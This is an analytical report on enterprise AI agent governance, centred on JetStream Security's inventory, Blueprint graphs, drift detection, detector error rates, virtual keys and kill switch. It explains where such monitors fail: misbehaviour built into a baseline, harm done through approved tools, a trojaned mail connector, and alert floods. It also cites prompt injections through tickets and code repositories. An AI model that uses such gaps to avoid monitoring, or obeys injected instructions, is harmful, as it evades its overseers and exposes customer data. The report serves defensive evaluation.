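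Grant Thornton also compared companies at different stages of AI adoption. Among those with fully integrated AI, 74% were very confident of passing an independent governance audit and 58% reported revenue growth from AI. Among those still piloting, the figures were 7% and 15%. The firm concludes that governance improves performance, and describes the groups as "the same organizations at different stages of the same journey". But it surveyed each respondent once, so the groups are different organizations. The cause could equally run the other way, since a company that makes money from AI has the funds and the motive to build controls around it. The same objection applies to a Cloud Security Alliance study with Google Cloud, which found a similar link between mature governance and readiness for AI.

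Many companies also deploy agents without waiting to trust them. In its launch post, JetStream describes executives who deploy agents faster than they can understand them, and a few paragraphs later, companies that are "sitting on game-changing AI agents" they can't deploy. Both can be true of one company if its engineers launch small agents freely while its board holds up the important ones, but deploying agents too fast to understand them is hardly evidence that a lack of trust is holding anyone back.

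The surveys suggest that companies are deploying AI agents faster than they are setting up oversight. In Deloitte's survey, 23% of companies already used agents at least moderately and 74% expected to within two years, while 21% had a mature model for governing them. *The Governance Gap* (2026), a survey of 252 technical decision makers by the investment firm Georgian, also finds that deployment has outpaced governance. Nearly three in four of Grant Thornton's respondents were giving agents access to data and processes, but only one in five had a tested plan for when AI fails.

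Yet only 5% of Grant Thornton's respondents let agents carry out high-stakes decisions without human review, and 60% limited them to automating moderate-risk tasks. JetStream's argument is probably strongest here. A lack of trust seems to limit what companies let agents do on their own more than whether they use agents at all. A company may let the support agent draft a refund email for a person to send long before it lets the agent issue the refund.

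### Shadow AI and what it costs

A business may need governance even if distrust isn't holding it back, because its staff use AI anyway. Employees' own answers support what Phipps told Nolan about confidential data in personal accounts. According to Computer Weekly's *How GenAI is breaking traditional cyber security awareness tactics*, Gartner found that over 57% of employees use personal AI accounts for work and that 33% admit to putting sensitive information into public or unapproved tools. Employees' answers are better evidence than security leaders' suspicions, though people may under-report what they know is against the rules.

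The best-known figures on the damage come from IBM's yearly study of data breaches. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) describes a study of 602 organizations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute conducted the research, and IBM sponsored and analyzed it. The average breach cost $4.99 million. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that shadow AI was involved in 43% of incidents, up from 20% in 2025, and that these incidents cost an average of $5.39 million, up from $4.63 million.

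Every organization in the study had suffered a breach, so the 43% doesn't directly measure how many businesses have had trouble with shadow AI. The rise may partly reflect wider use of AI and more investigators looking for shadow AI. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $400,000, or 8%, more than the average for all breaches in the study, but shadow AI didn't necessarily cause the difference. Larger companies have more employees using unapproved tools and also tend to have more expensive breaches. ITPro's *AI breaches aren't just a scare story any more* reported that IBM had put the added cost at $670,000 a year earlier for organizations with high levels of shadow AI.

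IBM also looked at attacks on companies' AI models and applications, which about a fifth of the organizations reported. Of these, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), only 40% of all the breached organizations reported using access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions are comparable, about half of the organizations that had no AI breach lacked the controls too. The gap between the two groups is still large, which suggests that access controls help.

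According to IBM, the most common causes of these attacks were compromised plug-ins, applications and the interfaces programs use to exchange data (27%), and badly configured cloud services (also 27%). Existing security products, including some that IBM sells, address many such weaknesses. But fewer than half of the organizations secured the non-human identities in their AI workflows, a gap much closer to JetStream's business.

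More than two-thirds of the organizations had no governance processes to limit shadow AI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Baker Donelson puts the share without AI governance policies at 68%, up from 63% a year before. IBM's evidence therefore supports the claim that companies need better control over AI, but not the claim that they hold back from using it until they have that control.

Hui's figures on agents deserve more caution. He quotes a February 2026 survey of 750 technology leaders in the US and UK by Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs and agents. By his account, 47% of the roughly 3 million agents at their companies were not actively monitored or secured, and 88% of the organizations had experienced or suspected an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year. Gravitee benefits when people worry about unmonitored agents, and Hui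 took the numbers second-hand from another company, Zuplo. Three million agents across 750 companies would average 4,000 each, which seems high for early 2026, so the total may be an estimate for a much wider group. The 88%, like Gartner's 69%, includes suspected incidents as well as known ones.

### Whether governance software would remove the obstacles

JetStream says governance deals with the other explanations too. Beside the UBS figure, its Blueprints paper describes unclear returns, security compliance, data quality and integration as "each solvable with modern AI governance". The passage names UBS, but the claim reads like JetStream's own addition, and it doesn't fit Keirstead's remark about the missing use case.

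JetStream Security says on its website that tracking AI spending by model, agent, workflow and owner makes the return "provable". This is partly right, because the return depends on cost and many companies don't know what each agent costs. If a support agent used $3 of computing per ticket, its manager could compare that with the cost of a person's time. But the manager would also need to know how many hours the agent saves and how many customers it annoys, and neither appears in a log of model usage. Good accounting might even show that the agent loses money, which would be useful to know but would keep the pilot out of production.

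The case is weaker for problems with data and integration. A map of which databases an agent reads can help an engineer trace a wrong answer to a bad record, but somebody still has to correct the record. An inventory of approved connectors might save a team from building a duplicate, but it won't make a 20-year-old billing system easier to connect. Unreliable output is even harder to address this way, because an agent can promise the wrong refund while using only the data and tools its employer approved.

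A lack of software doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to AI governance. AI Data & Analytics Network's *Only a quarter of businesses have a fully implemented AI governance program* reports that respondents to one survey blamed unclear ownership (44%), insufficient expertise (39%) and limited resources (34%). Fewer than 15% saw a lack of tools as the main problem. An executive at AuditBoard, which sells risk-management software, endorsed the findings, even though they give buyers a reason to spend less on such products. JetStream can record an owner for every agent, but it can't make managers accept that responsibility.

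Still, some governance is nearly impossible without software. One AI leader interviewed by Deloitte discovered that their company had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running. No committee could keep such a list by hand for thousands of agents. Software can provide much of the visibility described in JetStream's third premise and some of the control, but accountability depends more on people.

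Trust does not always require this much governance. A company can start with low-stakes tasks, have a person check each result, and give the agent more freedom as it builds a record of good work. Deloitte says the most successful companies begin with lower-risk uses and add governance as they go. JetStream's product is more relevant when there are too many agents for people to check, or when an error would do serious damage and be hard to reverse.

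### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Surveys that ask executives to choose causes from a list can't show whether a lack of trust holds back AI, because the answers depend so much on the list. Records of individual pilots would be more useful. For each stalled pilot, a company could note whether the agent met its accuracy target, whether its expected savings exceeded its cost, and who stopped the project. If JetStream is right, many of these pilots will have passed both tests before a security team or board blocked them. If unclear returns are the main cause, few will have reached a security or board review.

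An experiment would be better still. A bank with 20 divisions could buy a governance platform and randomly choose ten divisions to get it in January, with the rest getting it in July. If a lack of trust is holding AI back, the first ten should have moved noticeably more of their pilots into production by the end of June. The bank should then check a year later whether those agents are still running and covering their costs. If it has switched most of them off, the old reviews were probably stopping projects that weren't worth running.

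JetStream could more easily publish how many pilots its customers put into production before and after they bought the software. That comparison would be much weaker evidence, because models improve from month to month and a company that buys a platform for governing agents has usually already decided to deploy more of them.

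## How the platform maps agents and detects changes

JetStream's software lists the AI that a company uses, maps how the parts of each workflow connect, and raises an alert when a workflow departs from the map that someone approved. JetStream has described the list and the map in some detail but has published much less about how the software detects these departures.

### The AI Manifest

In its March white paper on Blueprints, JetStream Security describes the AI Manifest as a live catalog of agents, AI-enabled applications, models, datasets, MCP servers, browser extensions, and the human and non-human identities involved. Each entry should have an owner and links to related entries. For example, the Manifest could show that the support agent logs in to the customer database with a certain account, and that the support manager is responsible for both.

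JetStream collects this information from several kinds of source, because no single one covers everything. For the support agent, they might contribute the following:

| Source | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Model providers, such as OpenAI | Which model the agent calls, how many tokens it uses and which key pays |
| Cloud and office software, such as AWS or Salesforce | Where the agent runs and which records it opens |
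| Identity systems, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID | Which account it uses and who created that account |
| Endpoint tools, which monitor laptops and servers | Whether a second copy runs on somebody's laptop |
| MCP servers | Which tools it calls |
| JetStream's browser extension | Whether support staff also paste tickets into a public chatbot |

Laptops are the hardest place to search. In *The AI Inventory Problem Your Security Stack Wasn’t Built to Solve*, Keith Weisman, JetStream's head of forward deployed engineering, recommends a temporary scan, in which a small program searches the machine, sends its findings to a central store and deletes itself. He grants that a company can use its existing endpoint tools, which can look for a known application by its name or a fingerprint of its file. But an MCP connection may be only a few lines in a settings file, and he says endpoint tools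 generally can't read the contents of files to find it. In *You Can’t Govern the AI You Can’t See*, he gives the example of a renewals analyst whose home-made agent drafts emails through an MCP server the analyst found on Reddit. Weisman also reports, without giving counts, that JetStream's assessments commonly find unapproved coding agents, and provider keys stored in plain text, on employees' devices.

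A temporary scan shows only what was on the machine when it ran. Scans could miss an agent that somebody builds on Tuesday and deletes on Thursday, and it would then appear in the Manifest only if another source had detected it.

A gateway also misses AI activity that doesn't pass through it. Weisman argues that a gateway covers contractors' laptops and personal devices, which software installed on company machines would miss, but it covers only those that send their AI requests through it. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that gateways don't capture activity inside a vendor's own software, custom application logic, or messages between agents within a proprietary system. JetStream acknowledges in *An AI Gateway Is Insufficient Security Without a Control Plane* that customers run many agents on cloud and office platforms whose traffic can't pass through a gateway. To map those agents, JetStream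 has to rely on whatever records the owners of those platforms make available.

If an agent is missing from the Manifest, nobody has approved a Blueprint for it and it won't trigger drift alerts. A manager will see no more alerts about it than about an agent that behaves perfectly.

### How JetStream builds a Blueprint

A Blueprint is a graph: a set of points (nodes) and the links between them (edges). JetStream's white paper lists four steps for building one: correlate runs, resolve relationships, construct the graph, and establish a baseline. It describes each step in about a sentence, so the explanations below rely partly on how such systems usually work.

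Correlating runs means working out which events belong to the same run. When the customer writes about her two October charges, the ticket system logs a read, the database logs a query, the mail system logs a message and the AI provider logs several requests. These records are in four places and in different formats. Joining them is easy if the agent's software attaches the same run number to every call. Without that number, JetStream would have to match events by account and time, and if the agent handled two tickets at 10:42, it could join the first half of one run to the second half of the other.

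The second step, resolving relationships, replaces the names in those records with entries in the Manifest. The same agent may appear in the database as "svc-support-04" and in the provider's records only as the last four characters of a key, while the support team may call it the refund helper. JetStream has to establish that all three refer to the same agent. Matching can't separate agents that share an account, so JetStream gives each agent its own identity and keys.

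JetStream then constructs the graph. Its nodes are assets and identities, and its edges are what JetStream calls "flows and decisions", each backed by time-stamped evidence. For the refund ticket, the graph would have eight nodes and seven edges, with evidence like this (the times are invented):

| From | Edge | To | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | sends text to | Language model | Provider's log, 10:41:58 |
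| Support agent | reads the ticket in | Ticket system | Tool call, 10:42:03 |
| Support agent | requests a record from | Database MCP server | Tool call, 10:42:07 |
| Database MCP server | queries | Customer table | Database log, 10:42:07 |
| Support agent | logs in as | Service account | Identity system's log, 10:42:07 |
| Support agent | sends the reply through | Mail system | Tool call, 10:42:21 |
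| Service account | belongs to | Support manager | Ownership record, March 2 |

A Blueprint takes more than one run to build, because different tickets can lead the agent to different tools. A ticket about a lost parcel might lead it to a shipping tool, and a ticket in Portuguese to a translation model. After a few hundred tickets, the graph would contain all of these branches, and hundreds of log entries would support the edge to the customer table. JetStream promises "immutable logging" on its home page, *AI Is Ready. Trust Isn’t*. The log entries need that protection because an intruder who could edit them could also edit the graph.

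The last step is to establish a baseline, the approved pattern with which JetStream will compare later runs.

An edge between two agents in a graph doesn't always mean that one relied on the other. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in systems of several agents, draws an edge from agent A to agent B if B runs after A, even though B may have ignored everything A produced. *GRADE* (2026), which also represents agents' runs as graphs, makes the related point that rebuilding a trace afterwards recovers the order of execution and "not the reliance beneath it". JetStream hasn't explained how it distinguishes order from reliance. An engineer investigating a wrong refund would need to know which record the agent relied on, and a list of everything it opened first would be little help.

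### What a Blueprint adds to other records

Companies already keep several kinds of record about their software, and a Blueprint overlaps with most of them.

A log lists events one at a time, so a reader has to work out, for example, that a query was part of a refund. JetStream Security's *Security-First AI Governance* states, "Logs show events", and argues that governance requires understanding chains of actions.

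An execution trace links the events of a single run from the first request to the last, so the table above is close to a trace with owners added. But a trace doesn't show whether anyone had approved what happened. A Blueprint combines many traces and marks which of their patterns the company permits.

An architecture diagram shows what the designers intended, usually on the day someone drew it. If an engineer later connects the support agent to a new tool, the diagram is out of date until someone remembers to update it.

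A Blueprint most closely resembles a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that companies use to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Rusty Perry, in *A Policy Is Not a Control*, compares a Blueprint to a bill of materials "for a system that rewires itself", with change control added. Perry sits on JetStream's advisory board and spent much of his career managing the risks of financial and industrial models. He mainly argues that a list of parts doesn't show how the parts connect, and that unplanned risks tend to lie in the connections.

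The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. agent-bom, an open-source tool, also produces bills of materials for agents and MCP servers, draws graphs of them and estimates how far a flaw could spread. Its documentation includes a sensible warning that a path in the graph doesn't prove that anything ran or that an attacker exploited it. JetStream mainly adds evidence from real runs and a record of who approved what.

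### Blast radius

The blast radius of a fault is everything the fault could affect. JetStream can compute it on a graph by starting at one node and following every permission edge until there are no new nodes to reach. The blast radius of a proposed change is the number of nodes an agent could reach after the change minus the number it could reach before.

Suppose the support team wants to connect its agent to the finance department's MCP server, perhaps only to get refund data. The server's own account can open four datasets: invoices, refunds, supplier contracts and payroll. The manager is asked only to let the agent call the server, but if she approves, the agent can reach five more nodes, the server and its four datasets.

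Blueprints show what an agent could reach, both directly and through something else, before a change goes live, according to *The Agent Is Already Running. Now What?*, JetStream Security's account of a conference talk by Anand, its technology chief. Anand gave the example of an agent that gets one extra permission, then one new tool, then one new data source. Each looks minor to the person who approves it, and nobody has mapped what the three let the agent reach together.

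The same graph can be used to find which agents depend on a tool. Perry points out that every agent that calls a tool inherits the tool's weaknesses. If the company learns that its mail connector has a flaw, an engineer can trace the graph back to, say, the 12 agents that use it without asking every department.

The calculation works only if the graph contains permissions as well as past behavior. The support agent's over-broad account can open payment details that the agent has never read. A graph of its past calls would omit them and so understate the blast radius where the manager most needs to know it. To include them, JetStream has to read the permission settings of the database, the MCP server and the identity system. It evidently reads some of these, because Blueprints show where an agent's permissions exceed its actual use, according to the account of Anand's talk. But an MCP server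 run by an outside vendor may reach its data through an account that the customer can't inspect. Weisman says JetStream's staff commonly find "hidden API relationships", meaning unseen dependencies between services, which leave the blast radius of a failure unknown.

The number of nodes is also a crude measure of danger. Access to payroll is riskier than access to four public holiday calendars, and permission to delete a dataset is riskier than permission to read it. The manager still has to check which five nodes the permission would give access to.

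### Drift detection

Once a workflow has a baseline, JetStream's drift detection compares new activity with it. The March white paper gives these examples of what should raise an alert:

- the agent touches a dataset, calls a tool or uses a model that nobody approved
- it switches identity unexpectedly
- it links systems across organizational boundaries
- it spends more than the threshold for its Blueprint

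An alert should identify the step that changed, the identity behind it and the assets involved. In one of JetStream's scenarios, a support agent starts querying a financial dataset. The security team blocks the new access at the gateway while engineers find out why the agent started the queries.

The team could also have decided that the agent needs the dataset. JetStream would then add it to the baseline and save the result as a new version of the Blueprint. It would keep the old version, so if an auditor asks in December what the agent was allowed to do in August, the company can show the version that was in force. Perry says a published Blueprint that has drifted requires a review, so a team shouldn't be able to leave the difference unresolved.

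Most drift is probably innocent. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives examples in its guidance on agents, such as a safety setting that somebody changes during an incident or an experimental override that nobody reverses. Perry notes that an agent can also change without anyone at the company touching it, because a provider updates a model or a tool. Whether JetStream would notice depends on how precisely it records each part. A new model is easy to detect if the provider gives it a new name, but if the provider keeps the old name, the list of parts looks the same as before.

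Approvals can cause a slower kind of drift. A reviewer who accepts one reasonable change a week will have accepted 52 after a year, and might have rejected the resulting agent if she had seen all the changes at once. AWS advises teams to explicitly designate a known good version as the baseline, since the most recent version may be an hour old and unproven. JetStream's version history would make this possible, but someone would still have to choose the version.

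An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill while using only approved parts, and the cost threshold would stop that before long. The threshold does little against theft, because copying one valuable record may cost less than a cent in tokens.

Comparing parts also misses harm that an agent does with approved parts. In its August article on gateways, JetStream describes postmark-mcp, a connector that let agents send email. The publisher released 15 clean versions, but in September 2025 researchers found that version 1.0.16 contained a new line of code that sent a hidden copy of every message to an attacker. An agent using it still had the same model, mail tool and account. A Blueprint that recorded only those names would have shown no change, and one that recorded the exact version would have shown a routine update.

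The company's announcement of Clearance gives a similar example that doesn't involve a bad connector. An agent may be allowed to look up a customer's record, prepare an attachment and send email, and the harm comes from adding an outside address as a hidden recipient. By August, JetStream was describing two kinds of drift: configuration changes, such as a new model, and "behavioral change across a sequence of actions". Software can detect the first with a lookup, such as checking whether a dataset is on the approved list. To detect the second, it has to assess whether a combination of permitted steps is suspicious, and it will sometimes be wrong.

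### Whether the baseline comes before or after launch

JetStream's papers leave it unclear where the approved pattern comes from. According to the March white paper, Blueprints are "system-generated" and "grounded in observed runtime behavior", and the baseline is the last of four steps that all start from records of what the agent has done. In that version, the company watches the agent before approving the pattern. But according to the account of Anand's talk, "A Blueprint requires the description to exist before the workflow goes live", which would put approval first.

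The white paper uses "Blueprint" for both a map that updates automatically as the environment changes and the contract that the agent must keep. One graph can't be both, because a contract that changed to match the agent's behavior would never reveal drift. JetStream presumably keeps a live map alongside an approved version. That fits one of its scenarios, in which a new MCP server first appears in the Blueprint and joins the baseline only after a review.

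The two accounts of the baseline may describe different situations. A company that already has 200 agents running when it buys JetStream has to start by observing them, but it can require a description for each agent it adds later. JetStream doesn't say this, though, and which account applies matters a lot when an agent has misbehaved from its first day.

Suppose the support agent reads payment details with every ticket because its account has too much access and a query is badly written. If JetStream watches the agent for two weeks and proposes the behavior it observes as the baseline, that baseline will include reading payment details. A reviewer with 40 nodes on the screen and 30 more Blueprints to approve that afternoon might miss this. If she approves the baseline, the agent can keep reading payment details for years without raising an alert, and the first change JetStream records could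 be an engineer's fix to the query.

If the description were written in advance, the same fault would show up on the first ticket, because the agent would read payment details when the description permitted only order histories. This depends on the quality of the description. If the developer who set up the over-broad account also writes the description, he may put "customer table", which would permit access to the payment details as well.

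*SentinelAgent* (2025), a research system for monitoring groups of agents, takes a middle course. It builds its first graph before the agents start work, using their assigned roles, task descriptions and tool descriptions. It then infers from their capabilities and permissions what abnormal behavior would look like, and refines these expectations as the agents run. JetStream could do something similar and ask the owner to explain every difference between the specification and the first weeks of observed behavior. That would direct the reviewer's attention to the payment details rather than the other 39 nodes.

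### Error rates in recent research

Neither JetStream nor any outside tester appears to have published accuracy measurements for the platform's drift detection, but researchers have tested similar ideas. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, defines the detection task as identifying departures from normal or expected behavior, and treats explaining them as a separate task. It divides the departures into execution failures and safety risks.

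*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes the system whose inputs are most like those of JetStream's. It uses only what a gateway can record: the tools an agent calls, their inputs and outputs, and their order. The system infers from past normal runs which tools come before others and which are interchangeable. It splits the runs into short standard sequences and derives rules for when each is appropriate. A new run must pass a check on order and then a check on meaning. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that directs patients to hospital departments fails the second check if it sends somebody with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat clinic, even though it calls the right tools in the right order.

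The system needs a language model to apply its rules, and its results depend heavily on which one. With the best model, DeepSeek-V3, it caught 96.3% of abnormal runs in the hospital scenario, and 96.7% of its alerts were correct. With a much smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, only 72.2% of its alerts were correct. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 imply about ten false alarms among 300 normal runs, or 3.3%. The share of correct alerts is so high partly because half of the test runs were abnormal, far more than a company would accept from its real agents.

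Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, where staff attacked one of the company's own working agents. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 manipulated sequences, including one in which hidden instructions in a public code repository made the agent write its report before checking the code. The researchers give no false-alarm rate for that trial.

TraceAegis learns from runs that somebody has labeled normal, so it would have the same trouble as JetStream with an agent that misbehaves from its first day. By design, later data can add to the relationships it has learned but can't remove any. If the support agent's faulty query were among the first runs, the system would still treat it as normal however well the agent behaved afterwards.

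Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, judge the whole graph of a run at once. They turn each run into nodes for its steps and edges for order, delegation and the flow of data. Two neural networks then convert the graph into a list of numbers, one from the content of the steps and the other from the shape of the connections. The networks train only on normal runs, along with copies that the researchers damage in one small way, for instance by making a step take its data from the wrong source. The normal runs fall into 150 clusters. If z is the position of a new run and c₁ to c₁₅₀ are the centers of the clusters, the run's score is the squared distance to the nearest center:

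S = min over k of ‖z − cₖ‖²

Skynet flags the run if S exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that under 1% of normal runs would exceed it. With one cluster instead of 150, the system made about a third fewer detections. A company's agents do many kinds of normal work, and a single average doesn't describe any of them well.

Zhang and colleagues compared Skynet with six other detectors on 808 abnormal runs from three public collections. The table shows five of the seven detectors, with results for ATBench, the hardest collection, in a separate column.

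| Detector | Caught, all 808 | Caught, ATBench only | False alarms on normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | 89.4% | 82.7% | 0.89% |
| F-GAE, a general graph method | 86.9% | 84.3% | 2.14% |
| TraceAegis | 58.4% | 34.6% | 3.38% |
| Guardian, a graph method for agents | 49.8% | 18.3% | 0.18% |
| GuardAgent, which reads the text | 11.1% | 16.3% | 0.89% |

TraceAegis did far worse here than in its developers' tests. Part of the drop may come from the graph format that all the detectors had to use, which is less suited to a system that checks the meaning of each call. But Guardian's results also varied widely, from every attack in the two easier collections to under a fifth of those in ATBench, so a good score on one set of attacks is weak evidence of how a detector will do on another.

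Skynet's own figures have weaknesses too. All of the normal runs came from one dataset, in which agents do simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping, while the abnormal runs came from three others, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart. The researchers removed some obvious clues, such as the length of a run, from the graph methods they compared it with, but a fairer test would include normal runs from the same sources as the attacks. The detector wrongly flagged five of 562 normal runs, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%, and it might be higher for kinds of normal work that weren't in the data.

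Skynet was weakest at detecting agents' own failures and prompt injection through material an agent reads, such as a stranger's ticket, because those runs looked most like normal ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors like theirs need a separate check on content.

In *GRADE*, neural networks that learn from graphs did worse on agents' runs than a few simple measurements of the same graphs, though the comparison didn't establish why. If JetStream uses simple rules, they may therefore work at least as well as more elaborate methods.

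### How many false alarms a company would get

Even a very low error rate produces many false alarms if the software judges enough events. ATARC's *Securing the Agentic State* (2026), a guide for US federal agencies, estimates that 1,000 agents generate 7.4 million authentication events a day, and puts that at 148 times as many as human users generate. That is 7,400 events per agent, or about one every 12 seconds. The guide doesn't explain how its writers reached the figure. Several of them work for companies that sell identity products, and they state that the guide is not official guidance. The figure is best taken as an illustration of scale.

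Suppose drift detection had to judge every one of those events, and wrongly flagged one in 10,000. It would raise about 740 false alarms a day. If there were also ten real violations and it caught them all, the security team would get 750 alerts, of which 1.3% were real:

10 ÷ (10 + 740) ≈ 0.013

Checking the alerts at five minutes each would take more than 62 hours, a full working day for about eight people. The reviewers would find one real violation in every 75 alerts, and after a few weeks they might well stop looking closely. For half of the alerts to be real, the software could wrongly flag at most one event in 740,000.

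Judging whole runs reduces the number of decisions, but the published error rates for runs are much higher. If each run involved 20 authentication events, an assumed figure, 1,000 agents would complete 370,000 runs a day. Skynet's false-alarm rate of 0.89% would then produce about 3,300 false alarms. If ten runs were bad, Skynet would catch about nine at its published detection rate, so roughly one alert in 370 would be real. Zhang and colleagues describe a false-alarm rate below 1% as suitable for constant monitoring. That may be true at a smaller company, where 20 agents would produce about 66 false alarms a day on the same assumptions.

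JetStream's figures could be far better than this, because much of its drift detection probably just looks up whether an agent's datasets, tools and models are approved. An agent that uses only approved ones should raise no alerts, however often it logs in. If it opens a new dataset 5,000 times in an afternoon, JetStream can combine these into one alert. Most false alarms would then come from real but harmless changes, such as a renamed table or a routine connector update, and their number would depend on how often engineers change things. The arithmetic applies more strongly to behavioral drift, where the software has to determine whether an unusual sequence of approved steps is an attack or a response to an unusual ticket.

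In *You Can't Secure What You Can't See*, Paul Loeffler cites the 7.4 million figure on JetStream's behalf to argue that agencies should start monitoring their agents, and writes that with its product "drift surfaces immediately". He doesn't mention how many other alerts the product would raise. The field has no standard way to measure this yet. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI after deployment are still nascent. Until that changes, a buyer could plant a few dozen known violations among its own agents' ordinary work for a month, then count how many JetStream catches and how many other alerts the buyer's staff have to read.

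## Agent identities, revocable keys and the kill switch

When a drift alert shows that an agent is misbehaving, somebody has to be able to stop it. This is harder if the agent shares its access key with other agents. Suppose a company runs ten agents on models from one AI provider, and all ten use the same provider key. If the support agent starts emailing customers' records to strangers, an engineer can cancel the key, but that stops the other nine agents too. JetStream Security writes in *The JetStream AI Kill Switch* (2026) that agents usually run on shared keys like this, though it gives no figures.

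Even a key that serves only one workflow can be awkward to cancel. In *Burt has a key problem. Make sure that you don't*, Weisman imagines a company that finds one of its keys on a public website. The key runs the workflow that sets up accounts for new employees, and the person who built it left months ago without documenting it. Weisman advises checking the logs, limiting the key to the company's own locations if possible, and testing a second key before cancelling the stolen one. This is sensible, but the thief may be able to use the key in the meantime. TechRadar's *$15k bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* mentions a Japanese company that had about $128,000 of unauthorized use of Google's Gemini models even though its firewall restricted access by IP address.

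A company with ten agents could give each one its own provider key. But the support agent also needs keys to the ticket system, the database and the mail system, and an engineer would have to find all four keys to stop it completely. A company with 1,000 agents like it would have 4,000 keys, and JetStream's software is more useful at that scale.

### Who asked, which agent acted and who answers for it

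JetStream's Identity Broker links three identities to each action: the person who invoked it, the agent that carried it out, and the human owner accountable for the agent. If a support clerk asks the agent to look into the October charges, the record should identify the clerk, the agent and the support manager. The database log described earlier would have shown only a service account.

An agent can act without a person invoking it. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user from those that a schedule, an event or another agent triggers. When a customer's ticket starts the support agent automatically, no employee has invoked the action. JetStream doesn't explain whom it records as the invoker in that case, though the manager would still be accountable.

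Authentication means checking that a request comes from the agent it names. Authorization means deciding whether that agent may do what it is asking. Attribution means establishing who was responsible for an action, usually afterwards. A thief with a copy of the support agent's key could pass authentication, because the key is genuine. Authorization would limit the thief to what the support agent may do, but attribution would be wrong, because the thief's actions would be logged under the agent's name.

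A request can also pass all three checks and still be a mistake. If somebody has let the support agent read payment details it doesn't need, JetStream can identify the agent correctly, allow the query and record the right owner.

Authorization gets more complicated when an agent acts for a person. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* recommends allowing only what the agent, the user and the resource all permit:

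effective permission = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ what the resource exposes

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between lists. Suppose the agent may read orders, addresses and payment details, the clerk may read orders and addresses, and the MCP server offers orders and payment details. Only orders are on all three lists. If the company leaves out the clerk's permissions, she can get payment details by asking the agent for them, even though she couldn't open them herself.

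JetStream has not published a rule like Okta's. Its press release for the switch, *JetStream Releases 'AI Kill Switch' to Shut Down Individual Agents*, adds the system's "intent" to the three identities as a fourth factor. JetStream infers this intent from the Blueprint and past actions, but the release doesn't explain what happens when it conflicts with the permissions.

### How virtual keys replace real ones

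JetStream's Key Broker gives each agent a virtual key and keeps the real one in a vault. The virtual key carries the agent's entitlements, which are revocable permissions to access the models, data and tools in its approved Blueprint. Weisman compares the virtual key to a hotel keycard, which the front desk can limit to certain doors and cancel without changing any locks.

When the support agent calls the model, it sends its request to JetStream with the virtual key. JetStream checks that the key is valid and covers the request, then passes the request to the provider using the real key. The agent never holds the real key, so it can't leak it. Engineers can also replace the real key without changing the agents that depend on it.

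The idea isn't JetStream's own. SANS, a security training organization, describes the same general design under the name "credential broker". A piece published by the Cloud Security Alliance argues for going further and issuing a new credential for each task, since nobody can predict what an agent will need. It calls tracking the entitlements that agents accumulate "a cleanup operation dressed as a strategy". On its page for platform teams, JetStream promises "short-lived unique virtual keys for each agent", but "short-lived" could mean ten minutes or a month. A thief can do much less with a key that expires in ten minutes, even if nobody notices the theft.

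Weisman goes too far in calling a leaked virtual key "a non-event" on the grounds that the stolen copy is worthless outside JetStream. Until the key expires or somebody switches it off, a thief who can reach JetStream's gateway may be able to do whatever the key allows, which for the support agent includes reading customer records. The vault is also an attractive target because it holds the real keys for every agent. If the broker fails, all the agents that depend on it could stop at once, which is the same problem that shared keys cause, on a larger scale.

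### Using the kill switch

JetStream released its AI Kill Switch in late July 2026. Suppose hidden instructions in a ticket have made the support agent email customer records to a stranger. The company would use the switch as follows:

1. An administrator opens the agent's Blueprint page and looks at its blast radius, which includes the customer database and the mail system.
2. She clicks the switch, which revokes the agent's entitlement.
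3. JetStream refuses the agent's next request, because every call to a model or MCP server needs a valid entitlement. The other nine agents have their own entitlements and keep working.
4. JetStream records who disabled the agent and when.
5. Once engineers have fixed the problem, an administrator enables the agent again from the same page, and JetStream records that too.

Because the refusal happens outside the model, the switch could have stopped an agent like Summer Yue's, as long as its requests passed through the gateway.

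JetStream Security says the agent stops "in seconds", but that covers only the time after somebody clicks. The company also stresses that "nothing happens on its own", so a person has to notice the problem and decide to act. If an alert arrives at 2 am and nobody reads it until 8 am, the agent can keep emailing strangers for those six hours.

The audit record may not include the reason a system was stopped. JetStream's press release promises evidence of who stopped a system "and why", but its white paper mentions only the person and the time. An auditor would probably want the reason too, so the administrator should write it down.

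Rajamani said in the press release that being unable to stop one AI system without affecting others is "one of the chief reasons companies hold back on AI". Respondents to the UBS survey most often named a different obstacle, unclear returns, which a kill switch does not address.

### Cost tracking and the $82,314 key

Each request carries a virtual key that belongs to one agent, so JetStream can also add up the cost by agent, owner or team, even if the provider sends a single invoice.

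To show why limits matter, JetStream's white paper cites a report in The Register about someone using a stolen Gemini key to run up $82,314 in charges in about 48 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* attributes the story to a Reddit post by one of three developers at a Mexican software firm. The firm, which usually spent $180 a month on Gemini, feared bankruptcy, and a Google representative's first response suggested that the charges would stand.

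JetStream mentions the case right after mentioning the leak of thousands of Gemini keys. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* explains that some keys developers had published for services such as Google Maps could silently gain access to Gemini. Google has been replacing that type of key. Some Reddit users suspected that the Mexican firm's key had leaked this way, but there is no proof.

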